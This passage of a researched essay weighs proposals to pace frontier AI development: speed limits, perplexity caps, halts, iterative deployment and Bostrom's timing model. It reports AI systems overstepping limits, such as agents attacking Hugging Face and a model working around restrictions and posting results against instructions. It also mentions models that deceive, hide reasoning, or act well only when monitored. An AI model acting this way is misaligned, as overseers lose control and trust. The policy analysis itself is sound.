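If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.2, each takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and if r is 1.9, about 28 per cent less. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer and the loop fades out. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on whether r stays above 1 after AI has replaced the human researchers. Dong reports the paper's projection that full automation with returns like these could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

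At that speed, a two-month assessment would span as much progress as 20 months at today's pace. By the time the assessors finished, the company would have long since replaced the model they were assessing. The authors therefore think that checking models one at a time can't keep up, and they warn that "the window for action may close" once the process begins.

There are good reasons to doubt that it will go this fast. The estimates of r come from research done by people, and millions of AI researchers would all need computers for their experiments. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain and say that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs, among other things, could prevent it. In the interviews by Field and colleagues,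 participants raised computing power more often than any other limit, in 11 conversations. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

Forecasts of when it might happen are correspondingly loose. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. In his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. The effect measured so far is smaller: The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites findings by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Even a doubling would halve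 the time available for safety work on each generation, so the case for pacing doesn't depend on the five-week scenario.

### Building the brakes first

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. They reason that nobody can predict how much automated research will accelerate progress, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If governments find that they need to slow progress when it is already accelerating, they will have little time to work out how to check that everyone else is slowing down too.

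Chan and colleagues list many of the tools that the statement leaves unspecified. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and somebody would have the power to shut down high-stakes experiments. Automated research would run on networks with no outside connection. Governments would develop the means to verify an international agreement before they need one. The list also includes a speed limit on capability growth and concrete safety requirements for continued development.

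Preparing these tools requires little of companies compared with slowing down, and they lose almost nothing if the acceleration never comes. This makes the statement easy to support for people who disagree on other questions. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, writing that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. A signature therefore doesn't necessarily indicate support for slowing down. The statement also doesn't specify what evidence would justify using the tools, and governments that haven't agreed on this in advance may argue about it until it's too late.

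### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that companies should slow down now. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by infecting computers with software it controlled, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This was his personal judgement, and he didn't present it as a calculated forecast.

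His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, companies bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

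Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study these behaviours directly. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to improve alignment (making models behave as intended).

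The value of a delay depends largely on how companies use the time. A developer could delay a training run and use the months to improve its algorithms, which would make the next model a bigger jump than the one it postponed. Amodei also doesn't show that the remaining problems would take about two years to solve rather than ten. His estimate is more plausible for finding ways to catch cheating in current models than for controlling systems much more capable than people.

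His plan needs the support of governments, but he persuaded his competitors more easily. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

### Waiting before the next generation

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into five principles for legislation. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News describes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

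1. Risk assessment: companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as for general release. They disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency, or outside testers it has authorised, examines the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators: independent assessors inside each company check its safety measures and how it applies them.
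4. A speed limit: after a large increase in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Pacing: if a model reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security to match, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

These rules would move assessment to the stages where the risks described above arise. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

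Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports the risk assessments but doubts that they would restrain an unwilling company. He doesn't know how to specify a report that a company couldn't game. The power to block a model would restrain such a company only if the law defines "unacceptable" clearly enough for an agency to act before the company starts its next training run.

Anthropic is already trying a weaker form of the speed limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The pause gives people time to examine the new model before the company uses it to develop more capable ones.

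A waiting period barely matters when progress is slow, but it becomes a hard limit when progress is very fast. Suppose that a new model, once staff can use it, takes six months to help produce its successor. A 14-day wait makes that cycle about 8 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it about 50 per cent longer. However fast research becomes, if each model helps to build the next, there can be at most about 26 successive models a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait or 4 with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's trial period would therefore do little to slow a runaway process, while the period Amodei wants in law would slow it a great deal.

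The rule limits how often a company can take a step in capability, but not how large each step is. During the wait, the company can also keep using the previous model to work on the next one. Because the proposed law would apply after a large increase in capability, a company could make many small improvements and claim that none of them counts, so the definition of "large" would matter as much as the length of the wait.

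The exemption for safety research creates another difficulty. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic decides which work is about safety and which is about capability. The distinction is often unclear, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. The post also argues that nobody outside the company can verify Anthropic's calendar. Embedded evaluators could check some of this, which is one reason to want the third principle along with the fourth.

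### Pachocki's common limits

A speed limit measured in days does not account for how capable the models are. On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability, measured partly by a number called perplexity, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of N tokens,

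perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub> )

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Suppose that a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. The perplexity is then 2.83, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

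The logarithm of perplexity is simply the average in the brackets:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

Researchers also call this the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining reduces it, and OpenAI's published figures are log-perplexities. Converting them back into perplexities requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Machine learning researchers usually use the natural logarithm, as in the formula, but some use base 2, so the table shows both conversions.

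| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, natural log | Perplexity, base 2 | Ability Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | below 1.74 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
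| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 1.60 to 1.62 | Unknown |

All these values come from the same test text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Code is more predictable than most writing, so these values aren't comparable with scores on newspapers or novels.

Pachocki watches this number because he believes pretraining creates most of a model's abilities, and later training mostly brings them out. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, the model began to solve mathematical problems that researchers had worked on for years. He thinks AI could make similar progress in pretraining research as soon as 2027 by finding simple improvements that people have missed. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep pace.

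He proposes that developers first publish comparable figures. Before anyone uses a model in the next range, they would agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's safety cases. They would also set a limit and a concrete achievement that would allow them to pass it, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow in the same way. Because the limit would apply to what a company trains, it could work even if the company never releases the model.

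Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS points out, and these are the details companies are most likely to disagree on. OpenAI would already have passed a limit of 0.75 if its 0.76 model has a slightly better successor, while a limit of 0.60 might not affect anyone for years. The leading company has an interest in a limit just below its own latest score, because that would stop competitors at about the level it has already reached.

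He concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason in steps. And nobody knows the lowest possible value, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable.

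The minimum possible score is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the avoidable error the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed. The share would be 59 per cent if the minimum is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects that near the minimum, smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence, so a difference of 0.01 could matter a great deal.

Critics have shown how serious some of these weaknesses are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the first stage. A limit on perplexity alone would not have prevented any of this progress, including the arrival of models that reason and act as agents. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby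 Ord's concern that OpenAI's way of measuring may explain the shape of its curve, but doubts it.

Differences in how models divide text are easier to correct for. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, they score 0.80 and 0.89 per token. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that converts such scores to a common number of tokens. No similar correction exists for differences in training data, and a company could lower its score by training on text that resembles the test.

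Better prediction also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is. This matters less for limiting general capability than for ranking two similar models.

Supporters mostly reply that the alternatives are worse. One METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers limits based on perplexity to limits on computing power because companies increasingly get better models from the same amount of computing. His colleague Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity a natural thing to track and build limits around. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this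 was not clear in advance. The score is a warning that something new is coming, but nobody can use it to choose a level known to be safe.

A forecasting researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it follows the danger people worry about. Perplexity is very concrete, so it would work best as one of several triggers, alongside tests of cyber and research ability run after all training is complete. Pachocki himself wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

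### Pacing or halting

Under all three proposals, companies would keep building more capable models. Advocates of a halt disagree about what extra time can achieve. Slower progress lets safety methods catch up if they improve steadily with effort, but if no known method works on a system that can outwit its overseers, a slowdown only delays when somebody builds such a system.

One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would manage to trick them, and that many current safety schemes would then be useless. Nobody knows how far away that point is. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear in the next range of scores and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer following his plan could therefore cross a dangerous level without reaching the agreed limit, and might be unable to undo the result. On this view, companies can stop safely only well before that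 level, and they should stop now because they don't know where it is.

If training halted, existing models would stay in use. Doctors, scientists and programmers would still benefit from them, and safety researchers could study them for years. This makes Amodei's argument that current models are worth studying a weaker reason to train more powerful ones. His comparison with bacteria also works against him, because if researchers could learn little from the models of 2023 about those of 2026, they may learn little from the models of 2026 about systems far beyond human ability.

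Politicians have taken up part of this argument. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Such a ban is narrower than a halt to all frontier training, because companies could continue until they approach the forbidden level. But it needs a definition of that level and a way to detect it in advance, both of which Pachocki's limits lack.

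Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is strong against a pause by one company or one country, but much weaker against a pause that includes China. Mowshowitz thinks even an American pause would be less dangerous than Amodei suggests, because the American lead is larger. Governments have rejected even a slowdown, which makes a worldwide halt look unlikely for now. But their rejection is equally an obstacle to Amodei's own plan, whose last step also needs China's cooperation.

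It isn't obvious whether a halt or a speed limit would be easier to enforce. Under a halt, inspectors would only have to check whether a large training run is under way, while under a speed limit they would have to judge how capable each model is and what the company is using it for. But a country that secretly broke a halt would gain more than one that slightly exceeded a speed limit. Computers would also keep improving during a halt, so progress could jump when it ended.

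The second reason against a long halt is again the harm from delay, but on a larger scale, because a halt could postpone cures by years. Even that delay would be justified if the chance of losing control is anywhere near what the most worried researchers believe. So the argument from benefits depends on the third reason, that companies can build the technology safely.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful choices can make the risks very small. Examples such as testing and safeguards against misuse support Amodei's claim for today's systems, but they are poor evidence about models that recognise tests and conceal their reasoning. Amodei also promises to stop if building safely becomes impossible, but he doesn't say how Anthropic would recognise that this had happened.

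The critics haven't shown that building more powerful AI safely is impossible either. They think developers should have to demonstrate safety before they train a more powerful model, while Amodei is willing to continue under supervision as long as he sees a way to succeed. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, their disagreement would be mostly about China.

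## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Supporters of early release doubt that a developer can learn enough about a model before releasing it. Much of what a model does depends on the people who use it, and no laboratory can reproduce what millions of users do. Many add that waiting also does harm, because it delays benefits and leaves a few companies or countries in control of the best models.

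### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak models with far more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, experience with the current model is the best preparation for the next one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

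A company tests a model, adds safeguards and releases it. Customers and criminals then try things the testers never thought of. The company monitors use to find the resulting failures, fixes what it can, and turns the failures into tests for the next model. Since each model is only a little more capable than the last, its mistakes should be only a little worse. Institutions can also adjust between releases. A bank that hears crude voice imitations this year can stop identifying customers by voice before the imitations become perfect. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that people who have used AI themselves can take a fuller part in deciding how it develops.

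Models get far more use after release than during testing. One hundred testers working full-time for a month would spend about 16,000 hours with a model. If 100 million people each used it for ten minutes on the first day after release, they would spend about 17 million hours with it, roughly a thousand times as much.

But progress that is gradual from one model to the next can still be very fast. If AI speeds up AI research, a dozen small steps might come within a few months, and courts and schools need time to adapt however small the steps are. Releases also have to keep up with development. If the best models stay inside the companies, as Mills's sources describe, the public is adapting to models that are already out of date. The eventual release could then be the large jump that iterative deployment is supposed to avoid.

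Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history. The company had published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, so its early caution was compatible with learning from use. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the post very good given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

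### OpenAI's narrower version

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was applying the idea much more cautiously. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Some staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, for instance by working around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them.

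OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, although OpenAI graded its own results. It is much weaker evidence for early public release, because the users were employees and the company could stop the model at any time. Even with that control, OpenAI couldn't fully undo the harm when the model once posted results on a public website against its instructions. Other people saw the method before the company withdrew the post, and they went on to use it. The method was harmless, but a dangerous one would have spread just as easily.

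The 2025 post had allowed for this kind of caution. It predicted that some models would be too risky to release widely, and that OpenAI might offer them only to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and in November Altman said that fully autonomous AI development without human oversight is not currently safe, according to Mint's *'Heroes Have Flaws'*. Yet the company extended its GPT-6.2 models from professional users to ChatGPT after only six days, which left little time to learn from the first group.

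### People who die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed argument that delay is harmful. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a risky operation. Bostrom argues that waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

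In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 per cent would be acceptable. More generally, the condition is

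x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. The result depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

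These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety improves, which makes the case for haste much weaker. A person with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5 per cent. The following table applies this reasoning and leaves out refinements such as discounting the future.

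| Risk of catastrophe if launched now | Two months' wait pays if the risk falls below | One year's wait pays if the risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | Never pays |
| 5% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 48.7% |

If the risk is substantial, even a small improvement in safety justifies a few months of testing. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after the system is finished, because researchers can then study it directly. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He warns that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. He therefore opposes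 a long halt but supports assessment before release.

His daily death toll is also a poor guide to the harm of delaying the next chatbot. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach patients. If a new model prevented one death in 10,000, it would save 17 lives a day, and a two-month delay would mean about 1,000 more deaths. That is a serious loss, but it is one ten-thousandth of the 10 million deaths that occur in those two months.

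*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom notes that if future generations count too, very long delays can in theory be right when they lower the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003. When he introduced the paper on an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would also have to be considered. In the comments on the paper, a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The response was that this is true, but people have parents too, which is a reason to hurry.

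The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position of Bostrom's paper accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so on Bostrom's model he has more to gain from haste than most people. Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient takes the risk for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence takes it for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, since those who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch.

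### Stored-up computing power

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. One is an overhang, an unused stock of computing power and better algorithms that builds up while no one is allowed to train larger models. When the pause ends, companies could use all of it at once, and AI would advance more suddenly than it would have without the pause. The public would also have missed the chance to get used to the models in between.

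If the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months, the first model trained after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level in four doublings and could have looked for new dangers after each.

This is a strong objection to a long halt that ends abruptly, but it has little force against delaying a release, because training continues in the meantime, or against a short wait between models. At the same rate of growth, available computing power would increase by about 40 per cent during the 90 days that Amodei proposes, compared with the sixteenfold increase after two years.

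Governments could also end a halt gradually, by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Chipmakers would probably build fewer AI chips if their best customers couldn't use them for larger models, so fewer would accumulate. Neither remedy deals well with algorithms, which people can improve with small experiments and keep secret. Supporters of a halt lasting decades also need to answer Bostrom's most worrying case, in which the halt lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models and no government could control them.

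### Power in a few companies

If only a few companies are allowed to use the most capable models, they may gain an advantage over everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay that the power of advanced AI should be spread widely, not concentrated in a handful of companies, institutions or governments (summarised in Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in a statement to Congress on 1 December that all Americans should share the freedom to build with AI, "not limited to a handful of companies". He sees open-weight models as the way to achieve this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*.

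The worry has become more realistic now that companies discuss keeping models for internal use. A company with a model that can find flaws in any software, or do the work of thousands of researchers, could gain power over its competitors and perhaps governments. An assessment rule reduces this advantage only if it also covers internal use, as the one Amodei proposes does, because otherwise the company can rely on the model while everyone else waits.

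Early release doesn't necessarily spread power much. A company that sells access through its own servers decides who may use the model, at what price and for what. Publishing the weights does spread power, but it also gives the model to criminals and cannot be reversed. The argument that early release prevents concentration of power is therefore strongest for open weights, where mistakes are hardest to correct. For models with dangerous abilities, giving universities, hospitals and smaller companies supervised access would share the benefits at a lower risk.

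Huang's argument fits his own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to the many companies that run open models and also owns Hugging Face, which distributes them. That doesn't make him wrong. He also says in his statement that both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", so he partly agrees with people who want assessment first.

### Losing ground to China

President Trump told CBS in November 2026 that he doesn't "mind guardrails" but doesn't want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he also said China has no such restrictions. But China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, although these mostly concern content. Alberto quotes Trump's earlier view that "whoever wins AI wins".

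If AI determines which country has the stronger economy and army, a country that slows down alone takes a real risk. Bostrom warns that a pause may simply move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, and that an international agreement gives each party a reason to cheat.

Competition with China is a much stronger argument against halting training than against delaying release. A company that postpones a launch by two months can continue its research, and its government can still use the model for defence. Release may even help China, because Chinese developers can study a public model and download any published weights. A long delay could still hurt if foreign customers adopted Chinese models in the meantime, or if lost sales left the company with too little money for research.

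Huang's warnings about China are mostly about export limits on chips, not about when to release AI models. In IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he is discussing those limits when he urges Washington not to "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Someone could agree with him about exports and still want every American model assessed before release.

### AI as a normal technology

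The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind many of the warnings. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital won't trust a model with its patients just because the model scored well on a test, and this caution already protects people.

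They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by working on the model alone. The same persuasive email can be advertising or fraud, depending on who sends it and why, and the model that writes it doesn't have that information. They think it makes more sense to put defences where the harm would happen, such as in email filters, banks and DNA suppliers. More generally, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They think restricting AI to a few trusted developers would be hard to enforce and would probably make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few.

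Resilience is useful under any view of AI, because restrictions sometimes fail and model weights sometimes leak. Building resilience and restricting models conflict mainly over timing. Stronger defences take months or years to build, and delaying a model's release can provide some of that time.

Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that require adoption. A criminal can use a new model the day it appears, without retraining a workforce or getting a regulator's approval. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes suggests that AI companies adopt AI very quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before any customer had adopted them.

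Still, that attack fits the normal-technology view in one respect, since better computer security might have stopped it. Huang drew a similar lesson in September. Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that Huang attributed such incidents to companies moving from experiments to products, and compared AI to aviation, where constant concern with safety doesn't mean passengers should worry. The comparison supports his opponents at least as much, because airlines can't fly passengers in a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it.

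### Trusting companies and existing law

Zuckerberg thinks companies have enough reason to make their models safe. In September 2026 he wrote that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities", because nobody will want an agent that ignores instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security without asking competitors to do the same, which he described as part of its "day-to-day work". He also supports independent evaluators and wants companies to spend most of their computing power on products instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

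Customers will quickly abandon an agent that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to care about harm to strangers, and a fraudster will prefer the model that refuses least. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can choose to wait, but not that others would wait in the same position or that several months was long enough.

Liability covers some of the harm to strangers. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang said in September "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, and pointed to the civil and criminal liability they would face. He wants no new rules for AI until a gap appears in existing law. Liability works reasonably well when a company can pay for the harm and a court can trace it to a model. But a company worth $1 trillion can't compensate people for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit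 gives it too little reason to prevent an accident of that size. Lawmakers who wait for a gap to appear might also not find it until such an accident happens.

### Doubts about the warnings

Some opponents think the warnings themselves are wrong or dishonest. In September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called fears about AI's existential threats a "distraction" that is "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). He put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. Nobody has measured the risk of extinction, which is a fair objection to the warnings but also to Huang's estimate. The 2030 deadline also makes his claim easier to defend, since many people who worry about extinction don't expect it that soon.

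Huang's advice on release is closer to his opponents' than his rhetoric suggests. In August he told AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In September he said that companies unable to control their models shouldn't ship them, and he supported auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). In October he said he would stop supplying a customer that built unsafe AI, though Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, describes his remedy as acceleration. He leaves open who decides whether a company has control. If the company decides for itself, it could ship a dangerous model that it wrongly believes it controls.

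Others suspect that the warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto mentions the theory that Amodei's essay was a ploy ahead of that sale, but takes Amodei at his word because he was asking for regulation long before he had the power to shape it. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, but this is weak evidence of sincerity, since lawyers have good reason to include every conceivable risk.

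Marketing is a poor explanation for warnings by academics who sell no AI, or by employees who tell reporters anonymously that their company can't control its models, though it might explain some statements by chief executives. Delays that cost a company revenue are also better evidence of real concern than essays are.

The charge of regulatory capture is that big AI companies ask for rules because rules would hurt smaller competitors more. In a January 2026 interview, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the intentions of executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted" and said they are "advocating for themselves" (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). In TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop*, he asks why they talk to governments about regulations "to suffocate startups". He also thinks constant pessimism frightens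 people away from investments that would make AI safer.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes that Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei isn't worried enough to postpone the share sale. All of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what company employees do, many will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company's funders pay them the same as employees, they may hesitate to criticise the company.

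But Karpf concludes that governments should write and enforce the rules without letting the industry shape them, while Huang concludes that there should be fewer rules. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to object to particular rules and the people who draft them, but it doesn't show that releasing a model without assessment is safe. Rules that cover only frontier models also pose less danger to start-ups, few of which can afford to train such models, although small companies that build products on those models would still face delays.

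### Which harms people can learn from

Learning from use works well for harms that are frequent, small and reversible. If a model gives bad tax advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, ten million conversations will produce about 1,000 cases. The developer can study them, correct the fault and compensate the customers. This approach works less well for rare disasters, because the developer may have no clear evidence of the risk until one happens.

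Statisticians have a simple rule for how little a clean record proves. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

3 / n

Ten million conversations without a catastrophe show only that the rate of catastrophes is probably below 3 in 10 million conversations. If the model then has a billion conversations a month, that record is still compatible with 300 catastrophes a month. Nobody expects that many, but that is because of other knowledge about the model, such as tests of what it can do.

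A developer can learn about a serious harm before it happens by logging near misses, such as every blocked attempt to misuse a model or every attempt by an agent to leave its environment. This is the most promising part of OpenAI's approach in 2026. However, the developer must monitor the model closely, which is impossible once other people run copies of it. The approach also fails if the model behaves well whenever it detects the monitor.

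The sizes of recorded incidents also help show whether fixing faults as they appear is a reasonable policy. If incidents that cost ten times as much happen one-twentieth as often, most of the total damage comes from small ones, and the policy is reasonable. If they happen one-fifth as often, total damage doubles with each tenfold increase in size, and most of the harm will come from events that haven't happened yet. A developer could publish the number of incidents of each size for each model. The counts would have to include near misses, because the largest incidents are too rare to count.

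| Question about a model | Evidence that favours learning from use | Evidence that favours assessing it first |
|---|---|---|
| How much damage could one user do? | In trials, novices do little better than with existing tools | Novices complete steps that used to need an expert |
| Which incidents do most of the harm? | Incidents ten times as costly are far more than ten times as rare | They are less than ten times as rare |
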